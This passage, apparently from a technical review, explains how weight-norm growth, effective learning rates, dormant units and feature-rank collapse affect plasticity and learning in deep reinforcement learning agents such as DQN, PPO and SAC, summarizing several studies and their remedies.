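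Actors kept broader interference for longer than critics did. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, critics with their own networks had the highest rank early in training and actors had the lowest. When Lyle and colleagues trained fresh networks to copy the finished PPO policies, the copies did at least as well as the originals on new levels. The narrow updates therefore seem to come partly from the history of training, and not only from what the final policy has to do.

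These findings are compatible with the persistence of churn late in training. The rank describes whether updates change states in similar patterns, not how large the changes are. Even a small change in value can switch the preferred action if two actions are nearly tied.

### The number of linear regions

Training could also change behaviour by dividing the policy's input space more finely. A ReLU network splits its input space into regions, and within each region its output, before any final softmax or squashing, is linear in the input. For example, $\max(0,x) + \max(0,x-1)$ has three regions, with slopes of 0, 1 and 2. More regions allow more detailed control, so one might expect a skilled robot policy to have many small regions around the states it visits.

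In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) tested this with PPO on four simulated locomotion tasks, using 18 network shapes and five seeds. They counted how often a robot's trajectory crossed from one linear region to another, then divided the count by the number of hidden units and the trajectory's length.

Along a fixed trajectory from the final policy, this density rose by only about 50% over training. Along the robot's current trajectories, it fell, because the robot learned to move through a much wider range of states and the number of crossings did not rise in proportion. By the end, the density was about the same along the robot's own trajectories as along those produced by random actions, so the policy had not divided the states that matter for the task especially finely.

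SAC started differently but ended with a similar pattern, and PPO's critic also resembled the actor. Networks trained to copy an already trained policy did not show the general rise in density, but they also started from different initial weights, which may explain part of the difference.

Behaviour can improve a lot without a large increase in the number of regions, because training can also move the boundaries or change the linear function inside each region. Changing only the output weights, for instance, can completely alter the agent's actions without moving any boundary.

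### Weight distance and behavioural distance

The size of a weight change says little about its effect unless its direction is known. For a small change $\Delta$ in a policy's weights, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F \Delta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly each combination of weights affects the probabilities. Consider a policy with two actions whose logit difference is $z = 10\theta_1 + 0.1\theta_2$, and which currently chooses each action half the time. Raising $\theta_1$ by 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.00125. Raising $\theta_2$ by the same amount gives a divergence 10,000 times smaller. TRPO limits this divergence for each update instead of limiting the distance the weights move.

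A large change in action choices may not affect the return, as the late churn in Atari agents shows, so action changes and return need to be measured separately.

The measurement also depends on which states are used. A fixed set of states makes checkpoints comparable but may leave out situations that only the earlier or later policy reaches. States from the current policy reflect what the agent is doing at the time, but a change in the measurement can then come from the states rather than the network. Cohan and colleagues found that, in the same networks, the density of linear regions rose along fixed trajectories and fell along trajectories from the current policy.

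## Why weights grow and how growth slows learning

The effect of an update also depends on the size of the weights it changes. Moving a weight by 0.01 changes it by 50% if it starts at 0.02, but by 0.5% if it starts at 2. In most agents whose design doesn't limit the weights, the weight norm rises during training, so updates of the same length become smaller relative to the weights.

### Why the norm rises

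Many recent agents contain normalization layers. Layer normalization takes the summed inputs of a layer's units, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Inputs of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If all the incoming weights double, the inputs become 2, 4 and 6, but the normalized values stay the same. Batch normalization does something similar for each unit across a batch of examples. In both cases the network's output $f$ ignores the scale of the weights $\theta$ that feed into the normalization:

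$$f(c\theta) = f(\theta) \quad \text{for any } c > 0$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives $\theta \cdot \nabla f(\theta) = 0$, which means that the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, a plain gradient step $\eta g$ then always lengthens them:

$$\lVert \theta + \eta g \rVert^2 = \lVert \theta \rVert^2 + \eta^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

Suppose the weights are (3, 4), with norm 5. A perpendicular step of length 1 moves them to (2.2, 4.6) and raises the norm to 5.10. A second perpendicular step of length 1 turns the weights almost back to their original direction, but raises the norm again, to 5.20. Noise therefore increases the norm even when its effects on direction cancel out. This growth shows that the network has received updates, but not that it has learned anything. The smooth equations in the exactly solvable cases miss this effect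 because they assume infinitely small steps, which would keep the weights at a constant distance from the origin.

If every step has length $\eta$, a weight norm that starts at $N_0$ reaches $\sqrt{N_0^2 + \eta^2 n}$ after $n$ steps, so in a long run it grows as $\sqrt{n}$. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this growth as linear, which is true of the squared norm. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites an observation of square-root growth in transformers. With plain gradient steps, the norm grows more slowly, roughly as the fourth root of $n$, because the gradient shrinks as the norm rises.

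Noise also lengthens the weights of networks without normalization layers. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random step is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the weights, so it adds length in the same way.

Learning itself can add to the growth. As an agent improves, its expected returns rise, and so do the critic's targets. Klein and colleagues describe how networks then tend to store a large average target in their weights instead of their biases, and how the squared error turns large prediction errors into large gradients. Adam normally divides out the size of the gradient, but after a sudden jump in that size it takes oversized steps until its running averages catch up. In policies, softmax logits can keep growing even with exact gradients, as in the two-action example.

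In *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025) tracked critic norms on three simulated dog and humanoid tasks. They compared SAC with CrossQ, a variant of SAC that uses batch normalization. The norms rose in all the agents, and in CrossQ they rose faster and further when the agent made five updates per step of experience instead of one. Growth also depends on the task. In work on plasticity injection, a remedy covered in the next section, growth ratios differed by up to a factor of ten between Atari games.

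### How far Adam can move a weight

Under Adam, a weight with a steady gradient moves by roughly the learning rate at each update. A common rate for Atari agents is 0.0000625. Over a million updates, the total movement depends on how often the steps agree in sign:

- If the signs are random, the typical distance is $0.0000625 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.06$.
- If all the signs agree, the distance is $0.0000625 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 62.5$.

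A common way to initialize a layer with $n$ inputs per unit is to draw each weight uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 512 inputs, the range is ±0.044 and a typical weight is about 0.026. Steps with random signs would move a weight by about 2.4 times its initial size and raise the layer's norm by a factor of 2.6. If the steps all had the same sign, they would move the weight by about 2,400 times its initial size.

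No real weight is likely to come near the upper figure, but even a slight bias in the signs adds up over a long training run. Over ten million updates, random signs would raise the norm of this layer about eightfold. If 50.1% of each weight's steps went one way and 49.9% the other, the norm would rise about fiftyfold. The norm can therefore grow a lot even when the weights seem to move almost randomly from one update to the next.

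### The effective learning rate

In a network whose output ignores the scale of its weights, only a change in the weights' direction affects behaviour. The effective learning rate measures the step on that basis. Dividing the weights by their norm $N$ gives an equivalent network of norm 1, and dividing the step by $N$ shows what the update does to that network. Lyle and colleagues define the rate separately for two kinds of update:

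$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{N} \;\text{ (normalized updates)}, \qquad \tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{N^2} \;\text{ (plain gradient steps)}$$

A normalized update has the same length whatever the size of the gradient, and Adam's updates are approximately normalized. A plain gradient step is smaller relative to the weights by a further factor of $N$, because the gradient of a scale-invariant function is inversely proportional to the weight norm $N$.

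| Growth of the norm | Effective rate, normalized updates | Effective rate, plain gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 3 times | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 10 times | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| 60 times | 1/60 | 1/3,600 |

For example, a perpendicular step of length 0.3 turns weights of norm 3 by 5.7 degrees. If the norm triples to 9, a normalized step of the same length turns them by 1.9 degrees. A plain gradient step shrinks to length 0.1 and turns them by 0.6 degrees.

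Without normalization layers, weight growth can make gradients larger, and training then tends to become unstable instead of slow. In a ReLU network with three layers and no biases, for example, doubling all the weights makes the output eight times as large and the gradient for each layer four times as large. Klein and colleagues describe gradients that grow with the weights, which fits this kind of network but not a normalized one. They also note that large weights may do harm through sharper curvature, saturated units, and updates that affect either nearly all inputs or almost none beyond those in the batch.

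Lyle and colleagues produced both kinds of failure with small image classifiers. They trained each network on random labels, then replaced the labels with new random ones and trained it again, repeating this 500 times. Over time, the output became more sensitive to changes in the weights in the network without normalization and less sensitive in the network with layer normalization. Both networks did worse on later tasks. When the researchers rescaled the normalized network's weights to their initial norm after each task, it kept learning as well as a new network. Rescaling does not change what such a network computes, so this is good evidence that the norm itself caused the decline.

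### A hidden schedule in Atari agents

Lyle and colleagues turned this into a training method called Normalize-and-Project. It inserts layer normalization before each nonlinearity and regularly rescales each layer's weights to their initial norm. This rescaling, called projection, keeps the effective learning rate equal to the rate the researcher set. The update still changes the weights' direction, because projection only shortens them. Projecting after every update or after every 1,000 updates gave nearly identical results.

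An experiment with two copies of an image classifier showed that weight growth is equivalent to a falling learning rate. Both copies were trained with Adam from the same initial weights and on the same data, but one copy's weights were allowed to grow while the other's were projected to prevent growth. When the projected copy's learning rate was also lowered layer by layer to match the other's effective rate, the two copies learned identically. Adjusting the learning rate by the same amount across the whole network left only a small gap.

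They then applied the method to Rainbow, a version of DQN that combines several improvements. DQN and Rainbow normally use a constant learning rate, partly because their data keep changing. Holding the effective rate constant, however, often lowered scores compared with letting the weights grow, and in some games the agent failed to improve at all. Weight growth had been gradually lowering the effective rate, acting as a learning-rate schedule that the agent needed.

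Lyle and colleagues lowered the learning rate linearly from 0.0000625 to 0.000001, about the same reduction as a sixtyfold rise in the weight norm would produce. They chose this range to approximate the average growth across games, with a slightly lower endpoint. On 57 Atari games, Normalize-and-Project with this schedule outperformed standard Rainbow, Rainbow with layer normalization, and Normalize-and-Project at a constant rate. In several games, the explicit schedule worked much better than the implicit one produced by weight growth, so natural growth doesn't necessarily produce the best schedule.

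The timing of the decay also mattered. A fast decay brought quick early progress, but scores often levelled off at a lower value. Decaying over the whole run slowed early progress, and scores often rose late. Of the four schedules tested, ending the decay halfway through gave the best balance. In several games the score jumped near the end of the decay, and changing the final rate often changed when scores rose. Lyle and colleagues conclude that agents can learn some parts of the value function only with small steps. This is plausible because large steps keep disturbing the predictions, and an agent can't reliably rank two actions whose values differ by less than the disturbance.

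The same account could explain why weight decay often harms value-based agents. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which limits their growth and may keep the effective learning rate too high.

Weight growth becomes a problem if the agent has to keep learning new tasks. Lyle and colleagues trained Rainbow on ten games in sequence, for 20 million frames each, and then repeated the sequence. They kept the weights between games but restarted the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. On the second pass, agents with Normalize-and-Project learned about as well as new networks, while ordinary Rainbow did badly with or without layer normalization. Restarting the schedule restores the nominal learning rate, but the effective rate stays low if the weights have grown.

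### Weight magnitude and plasticity in PPO

Most of this evidence comes from agents that learn from a replay buffer. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) examined PPO, which has no such buffer. In the main task, an agent moves through a small maze, where it gains 1 point for each blue jewel it collects and loses 1 point for each red one. Each experiment had ten rounds, and the researchers changed the training data between rounds in one of three ways: shuffling the input pixels, replacing the 100 mazes with 100 new ones, or adding 100 new mazes to the old ones.

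Agents that kept their weights from round to round got worse at learning when the pixels changed or new mazes replaced the old ones, and did worse than agents that restarted from random weights each round. The result for new mazes is surprising because they came from the same distribution as the old ones, so one might expect earlier training to help. When new mazes were added to the old ones, keeping the weights helped somewhat in training but led to worse performance on unseen mazes.

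To find out what predicts the decline, Juliani and Ash compared agents trained with various remedies for plasticity loss. Agents with larger weights lost more reward relative to the first round, and so did agents with more dead units, meaning ReLU units that output zero for every input. Neither gradient size nor the amount of weight change between updates correlated significantly with the decline.

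In a single regression on all five measures, weight magnitude and gradient magnitude still predicted training performance, but the number of dead units did not. Weight magnitude therefore seems to account for the predictive power of dead units in training. On unseen mazes, only the number of dead units remained predictive.

As Juliani and Ash acknowledge, these correlations don't establish a cause. The remedies have effects besides changing weight size, so an agent with smaller weights may have learned better for some other reason. The results on remedies are more direct evidence. Several methods that pull the weights towards zero or towards their initial values reduced the loss of plasticity under all three kinds of change, while resetting only the final layer didn't work under any of them. Layer normalization solved the problem in training but gave inconsistent results on unseen mazes.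 Combining it with a method that pulls the weights back helped both in training and on unseen mazes. Any fall in the effective learning rate under layer normalization was apparently too small to harm training over ten rounds.

### Clipping and soft rescaling

Weight clipping sets a hard limit on each weight. In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024) multiply the range from which a layer's initial weights are drawn by a constant $\kappa$, then set any weight outside the new range to the nearest edge. For a layer with 64 inputs and $\kappa = 3$, the limit is ±0.375. If the initial weights are spread evenly over their range, the layer's norm can grow at most 5.2-fold. Unlike weight decay, clipping doesn't change weights inside the limit.

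One experiment compared PPO agents with and without clipping in four MuJoCo tasks, with 30 runs per task. Over 30 million steps, the returns of ordinary agents rose and then gradually fell, an effect known as policy collapse, while agents with clipping kept improving. The comparison shows only tasks in which collapse occurred, so it doesn't indicate how common collapse is.

These PPO networks had no normalization layers, and large weights didn't make their policies slow to change. Without clipping, the divergence between successive policies rose during training, and more hidden units became saturated. Clipping reduced both. Weight growth can therefore ruin an agent by making its updates too disruptive as well as by making them too weak.

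Elsayed and colleagues also trained DQN and Rainbow on eight Atari games with ten times the default number of updates per step. Both learned poorly without clipping and much better with it. The runs lasted only 10 million frames, so it is unclear whether the benefit persists over a standard run of 200 million.

Soft weight rescaling is more gradual. After each update, Oh and colleagues multiply the weights of layer $l$ by

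$$c_l = \frac{\lambda \lVert W_l^{\text{init}} \rVert + (1-\lambda)\lVert W_l \rVert}{\lVert W_l \rVert}$$

which moves the layer's norm a fraction $\lambda$ of the way back to its initial value. If the norm has risen from 1 to 3 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the new norm is 2.8. They proved that this keeps the weights bounded. The method also rescales the biases, so that the output of a ReLU network changes only by a constant factor.

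That factor does not change an image classifier's top choice, and Oh and colleagues tested the method only on image classification, where it generally matched or beat other remedies. The factor would matter in an RL agent. If two layers of a critic each shrink from norm 3 to 2.8, a predicted return of 50 becomes 43.6. Shrinking a policy's logits would make its actions more random. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action would choose the same actions immediately after rescaling, but its training targets would change. Using the method in RL would therefore probably require a separate way to preserve the output's scale.

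### Agents with fixed norms

Since 2025, several agents for controlling simulated robots have kept the norm of most weights constant throughout training. Palenicek and colleagues did this in CrossQ by scaling the weights of the first two layers to norm 1 after every update. They also applied weight decay to the output layer, lowered the learning rate and restored the target network that CrossQ had removed. On 25 tasks, their agent made five updates per step and was competitive with BRO, which makes ten and periodically resets its networks.

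*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SimbaV2, which fixes the norms of the weights and hidden features. It also rescales rewards and predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single value. Its average normalized score on 57 tasks was 0.892, compared with 0.780 for its predecessor, Simba. With eight updates per step instead of two, the score rose to 0.911. A variant with the same reward rescaling and distributional predictions but no norm constraints did not improve with more updates, which suggests that the constraints were necessary for this gain.

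One norm for a whole network can mislead because its layers can change differently. Lee and colleagues measured the effective learning rate as the size of the gradient divided by the size of the weights, so their values are not comparable with those from the formula above. In Simba's critic, this ratio rose during training in the layers that encode the input and fell in the layers that produce the prediction. In SimbaV2, it stayed stable in both groups of layers. Removing SimbaV2's explicit learning-rate decay lowered the average score to 0.863, in line with the Atari results, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

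Gradients can still vary in size when the norm of the weights is fixed. *XQC* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2025) combines fixed weight norms and batch normalization with a critic that treats value prediction as classification. The critic divides the range of possible returns into 101 values and assigns a probability to each. With the squared error used by ordinary critics, the gradient with respect to the prediction grows with the error, but with the classification loss its length never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$. This keeps the effective learning rate nearly constant, so the researchers can control it with an explicit schedule.

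Among 12 critic designs tested on one difficult task, making a simulated dog trot, those with more even curvature tended to earn higher returns. The full combination had the most even curvature and the highest return. It then performed well on 55 tasks with direct state observations and 15 with camera images, using about 4.5 times fewer parameters than SimbaV2.

The approach has also been used on real robots. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) limits the norms of weights, features and gradients, and reports better results than PPO and other strong methods across more than 60 tasks. A humanoid robot trained with FlashSAC climbed real stairs after about 4 hours of training in simulation, while PPO took nearly 20 hours. Weight normalization contributed only part of the improvement. It brought modest gains when Kim and colleagues added the components one at a time, and they kept it mainly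 because it made training more robust when experience was limited. *WarpSAC* (2026), which builds on FlashSAC, describes a looser constraint that scales down a layer's weights only if their norm exceeds a set limit.

### How the standard trajectory has changed

The path measurements earlier in the report come mostly from agents whose weights could grow freely. As the norm of these weights rises, each step changes their direction less than the last, and the weight path can appear to settle even at a constant learning rate. In an agent with fixed norms, the weights move on the surface of a sphere, and only the learning-rate schedule and the gradients determine how fast they change direction.

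A random-walk calculation shows how much this changes the path. In the calculation, the weights start at norm 1 and each update adds a perpendicular step in a random direction. The step length is 0.001, except in the last row, where it falls linearly to zero over ten million updates.

| Design | Norm after 10 million updates | Angle from start after 1 million | Angle from start after 10 million |
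|---|---|---|---|
| Free norm, constant rate | 3.3 | 45° | 72° |
| Fixed norm, constant rate | 1 | 53° | 90° |
| Fixed norm, falling rate | 1 | 50° | 79° |

If the weight norm is fixed and the learning rate is constant, the direction of the weights eventually stops depending on where it started. Letting the norm grow prevents this by slowing the change in direction, and a learning-rate schedule that decays has a similar effect. A large angle between an agent's first and last weights may therefore reflect the agent's design and learning-rate schedule more than the task.

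The usual distance measures also behave differently when the weights are kept on a sphere. On a sphere of radius 1, two unrelated directions are about 1.41 apart, and no two points are more than 2 apart. Displacement therefore levels off even if the weights keep moving, while path length continues to rise. The ratio of path length to displacement then rises even if the agent learns just as directly as before. The angle between successive checkpoints is a better measure of ongoing movement, and researchers can calculate it whether or not the weights are kept on a sphere.

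Other parameters can grow even when the norm of the fixed-norm weights stays flat. SimbaV2 has separate trainable scaling factors whose norm can exceed 1, and the modified CrossQ doesn't constrain the norm of its output layer. Researchers should report these parameters separately from the fixed-norm weights.

Many agents' weights are still free to grow, because PPO remains the dominant method for training robots in simulation and its standard form doesn't limit the weights. Weight norms no longer follow one standard trajectory. Agents being compared need to match in whether their networks have normalization layers, whether their weight norms can grow, and how their learning rates change during training.

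## Inactive units, falling rank and the loss of ability to learn

A network can become hard to train even if its weights stay small. Some of its units may stop responding to any input, and the others may start to respond so similarly that the network can't give different states unrelated values. Researchers have proposed both changes as explanations for loss of plasticity.

### How a unit stops learning

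A ReLU unit with a single input between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 has an output between 0.1 and 0.6. If a few oversized updates change the weight to 0.4 and the bias to −0.7, the weighted input plus the bias is at most −0.3, so the unit outputs zero for every input in that range.

Further training can't correct this directly. The gradient for the incoming weight and the bias is multiplied by the slope of the ReLU, which is zero for negative sums. The gradient for the outgoing weights is multiplied by the unit's output, which is also zero. Under Adam, momentum keeps the weights moving for a few dozen updates, and then they stop. The unit becomes active again only if its input rises above 1.75, which could happen if earlier layers change.

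Inactive units can freeze a large share of a network's weights. A weight between two hidden layers receives a gradient only if the units at both ends are active. If 30% of the units in each layer are inactive on every input, 51% of the weights between the layers receive no gradient.

A unit can also be nearly useless without being completely inactive. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore scored each unit by its average output relative to its layer:

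$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x |h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_x |h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the output of unit $i$ for input $x$, and $H$ is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is no higher than a threshold $\tau$. In a layer of four units with average outputs of 4, 3, 0.96 and 0.04, the layer's average is 2 and the scores are 2, 1.5, 0.48 and 0.02. The fourth unit is dormant at $\tau = 0.025$ but not at $\tau = 0$.

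According to *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025), this score misses units that have stopped learning in newer networks with layer normalization and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The paper proposes measuring each unit's gradient instead.

### Dormant units during training

Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units in DQN agents playing *Demon Attack* and *Asterix* rose steadily throughout training, even at a threshold of zero. They saw the same trend in other games and in SAC agents.

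Moving targets seem to be the main cause of dormant units. In an image classifier trained with fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell over time, but when the labels were shuffled at intervals, the number jumped at each shuffle. The number also rose in DQN agents that learned from a fixed dataset, so changing observations can't be the main cause. It fell when fixed random targets replaced those agents' moving ones.

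Units that became dormant usually stayed dormant, and deleting them during training did not affect the agent's performance. Making more updates per step of experience produced more dormant units. To see whether the network could still learn, the researchers took a DQN agent that had made one update per step, four times the usual number, and trained it to copy a better agent. Its performance got worse as this training went on, while a randomly initialized network steadily improved. The trained network had clearly become worse at learning, but dormant units may not have been the cause, because it differed from the new network in many other ways.

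ReDo provides a more specific test by replacing the dormant units. It periodically gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes. On 17 Atari games, DQN's performance collapsed as the researchers raised the number of updates per step from 0.25 to 2, but agents with ReDo benefited from the extra updates. Replacing randomly chosen units made performance collapse, so the benefit depends on which units the method replaces. These runs lasted 10 million frames instead of the standard 200 million.

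### How features lose rank

A critic's output layer computes a weighted sum of the features from its last hidden layer. If three states have features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the output weights can give them any three values. If the features become (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0), the values must be in the ratio 1:2:3. No output weights can fit targets of 5, 1 and 4, so the hidden layers would have to change. Inactive units reduce the number of usable features, but rank can also fall while every unit is active if the units all respond to the states in the same proportions.

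Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with the effective rank. They put the features in a matrix $\Phi$ with one row per state-action pair, and counted how many of its singular values it takes to reach 99% of their sum:

$$\text{srank}(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_k}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_d} \ge 0.99\right\}$$

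Singular values of 10, 5, 1 and 0.1 give an effective rank of 3. Values of 15, 1, 0.05 and 0.05 have the same sum but give an effective rank of 2.

When the researchers trained DQN on fixed datasets of Atari play, the effective rank fell after an initial learning period. It often ended between 20 and 100, although the layer had 512 features. Performance generally fell with it, and four times as much data did not prevent the fall. In agents that collected their own experience, more updates per step made the rank fall earlier and further.

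Several control experiments suggest that bootstrapping causes the fall in rank. The rank fell even when the critic evaluated a fixed policy, but not when the critic learned from actual returns. In a small gridworld, re-initializing the network before each round of fitting did not prevent the fall. Low rank can therefore pass from one network to the next through the targets, even without damage building up in the weights.

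Kumar and colleagues show how this can happen in a simplified model. Each round of fitting captures some patterns in the targets more completely than others, and the fitted values then become part of the next targets. If each round passes on 90% of one pattern and 10% of another, and both start with a strength of 1, then over many rounds the first approaches $1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$ and the second only about 1.1.

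### Overfitting to early experience

Frequent updates are especially risky at the start of training, when the agent has little data. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme case in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. After a SAC agent with a four-legged body had collected 100 data points, they updated it 100,000 times on those points and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new steps. They call this primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning.

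In a less extreme experiment, a SAC agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. A new agent that started with the failed agent's replay buffer learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, which showed that the data were not the problem.

To remedy this, the researchers re-initialized some or all of the layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. On the DeepMind Control Suite, with the best settings for each method, these resets raised the average score from 501 to 656 for SAC and from 569 to 762 for DrQ, an agent that learns from images. The benefit grew with the number of updates per step, and at 32 updates, resets more than doubled SAC's score. Agents often regained their previous level within a few thousand steps of a reset, but regularly emptying the replay buffer seriously harmed performance.

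A reset also makes the weight trajectory discontinuous, because it sets weights to random values. Displacement measured across a reset therefore reflects re-initialization as well as learning.

### Shrinking weight changes in repeated games

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far an agent's weights moved as it switched between tasks. A Rainbow agent played a sequence of Atari games for 20 million frames each and then repeated the sequence, keeping its weights and replay buffer. The longest experiments covered two billion frames and took 50 days.

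The agent had forgotten each game by the time it returned to it. It relearned the game more slowly on each visit and usually finished with a worse policy. Forgetting is a separate problem from loss of plasticity and does not explain the slower relearning, since a new network also starts without any knowledge of the game.

For *Alien*, the researchers compared the weight change over the first half of each visit with the change over matching stretches of training in an agent that played only *Alien*.

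| Measure | Agent cycling through games | Agent playing only *Alien* |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change on tenth visit, relative to first | 20% | 75% |
| Training loss | Grew large | Fell |
| Gradients | Fell almost to zero | Fell much more slowly |

The weights of both agents moved less over time, but for different reasons. The *Alien*-only agent had smaller errors to correct. The cycling agent still had large errors, but very few units in its later layers were active, so most of the weights there received no gradient. A falling effective learning rate can't fully explain the cycling agent's smaller weight changes, because it would not make gradients exactly zero. Smaller weight changes can therefore mean either that an agent has learned successfully or that it is failing to learn, and the loss helps to tell these cases apart.

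To keep more units active, Abbas and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a pair that outputs $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$. One of the two is active unless $x$ is zero. With this change, the agent maintained or improved its performance on later visits to all five games in one sequence, and its weights kept changing. The change made little difference to agents that trained from scratch on a single game, so it probably helped by preserving plasticity.

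The loss also depended on the tasks. When the agent cycled through ten modes of *Breakout*, its performance deteriorated, most of all in modes that gave it extra control over the ball. In *Freeway*, the agent relearned faster when it returned to a mode, and in *Space Invaders* its performance fell in only one mode.

### Testing for a single cause

Dormant units, low rank and large weights often appear together, so a correlation with poor learning doesn't identify the cause. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, measured the ability to learn directly. They copied a checkpoint with weights $\theta_t$, trained the copy on random new targets for 2,000 steps and recorded the final loss. Their measure of plasticity is

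$$\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta_t^*)\right]$$

where $\theta_t^*$ stands for the copy's weights after this training, $\ell$ is the loss on the new targets and $b$ is the loss of a simple baseline prediction. If the baseline loss is 0.5, a new network that reaches 0.05 has a plasticity of 0.45, and a later checkpoint that reaches only 0.3 has a plasticity of 0.2.

In one study, researchers trained 128 DQN agents on small tasks in which the agent received an image and chose an action. Weight norm, the rank of the weight matrices, the rank of the features and the number of inactive units each correlated weakly with plasticity, positively in one task and negatively in another.

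A change of sign rules out each property as a universal explanation, but a property could still cause the loss of ability to learn in one kind of network and have little effect in another. In the normalized image classifiers described earlier, for example, restoring the initial weight norm after each task preserved the ability to learn.

Lyle and colleagues found more support for an explanation based on curvature. Networks from later checkpoints reduced the loss on new targets more slowly and less steadily, but they did not get stuck early at a high loss. The researchers also trained one network by gradient descent and moved a copy in random directions by steps of the same length. The largest curvatures grew much faster in the trained network, and its gradients for different inputs began to conflict. Networks whose weights have followed paths of equal length can therefore differ greatly in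 their ability to learn.

The oversized steps that Adam takes after a sudden jump in gradient size can also inactivate units. With Adam's usual settings, the steps peak at about 6.6 times their normal size if a network fits its targets well and new targets then keep its gradients large for many consecutive updates. In an image classifier trained on labels that changed repeatedly, these steps inactivated most of the ReLU units. Making Adam's average of squared gradients respond faster and increasing the constant in its denominator prevented this.

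Among the remedies compared, those that smooth the loss, such as layer normalization, generally preserved plasticity best. Wider networks lost less plasticity, but even the widest that fit on one GPU lost some.

### Two explanations from 2026

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, trace part of the loss to the growing replay buffer. After $k$ episodes, the newest episode makes up only $1/k$ of the data. If the critic has already fitted the older data as well as it can, those data contribute no gradient at first. The next round of training then starts with the gradient

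$$\nabla L_k = \frac{1}{k}\,g_{\text{new}} + g_{\text{drift}}$$

where $g_{\text{new}}$ comes from the newest episode and $g_{\text{drift}}$ from changes in the bootstrapped targets. The factor $1/k$ is 100 times smaller after 1,000 episodes than after 10.

The researchers set the drift term to zero to conclude that the whole gradient shrinks as $1/k$. The drift is exactly zero only at the last step of an episode, where the target contains no later prediction. At other steps it could be the larger term, and the experiments on dormant units suggest that moving targets matter a great deal. The gradient also stops shrinking once a buffer of fixed size is full, because new data then make up a constant share of the buffer. Adam largely compensates for a gradient that shrinks uniformly, though noise from old samples could still obscure a weak signal from new data.

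Their theory includes a second mechanism, a loss of rank in the matrix that describes how an update on one input changes the output for others. In a large enough network, this matrix almost certainly has full rank when the weights are random, but it may not after the network has been trained. However, in the DQN agents that Lyle, Rowland and colleagues studied in 2022, a related matrix gained rank in games with frequent rewards.

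To counteract the shrinking gradient, Wu and colleagues proposed Sample Weight Decay, which draws recent experience from the buffer more often. A sample's weight falls linearly with its age until it reaches a minimum:

$$w = \max\left(w_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{\text{age}}{T}\right)$$

On a task in which a simulated humanoid has to run, this raised SAC's score by 17% to 30%, with the largest gain at five updates per step, the highest rate tested. The method also improved TD3 and Double DQN. Giving older samples more weight led to smaller gradients and lower scores. These results support the use of recent data, but they don't necessarily show that it helps by counteracting shrinking gradients. Recent samples also match the states that the current policy visits, which could help even if gradients had not shrunk.

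*SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) focuses on the weight matrices. The gradient passes backwards through each matrix, which scales it differently in different directions. If a matrix has singular values of 3 and 0.01, a gradient of length 1 reaches the earlier layers with length 3 if it lies along the first direction, and 0.01 if it lies along the second. This does little harm if the task depends on the first direction, but if a new task depends on the second, the earlier layers receive almost no signal.

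The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, here 300. In an image classifier that had to memorize a series of random labellings, the condition number grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the last. In an experiment that varied the singular values directly, classifiers that started with fewer large singular values needed more steps to fit their training images, which is good evidence that uneven singular values slow learning. The paper's theoretical bound is weaker evidence, because each tenfold increase in the condition number adds only a fixed amount to the minimum training time.

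The remedy, SingularClip, periodically clips all singular values to the range from $1/c$ to $c$. With $c = 4$, a value of 0.01 becomes 0.25, while a value of 3 stays the same. On the DeepMind Control Suite, SAC agents with SingularClip outscored agents with full resets at one, four and eight updates per step. In one humanoid task, agents needed about 400,000 steps to earn any reward, and those that reset every 200,000 steps never earned any. SingularClip keeps more of what the agent has learned than a full reset does. This could explain much of its advantage, which weakens the comparison as evidence that uneven singular values were holding the agents back.

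### Ordinary training on one task

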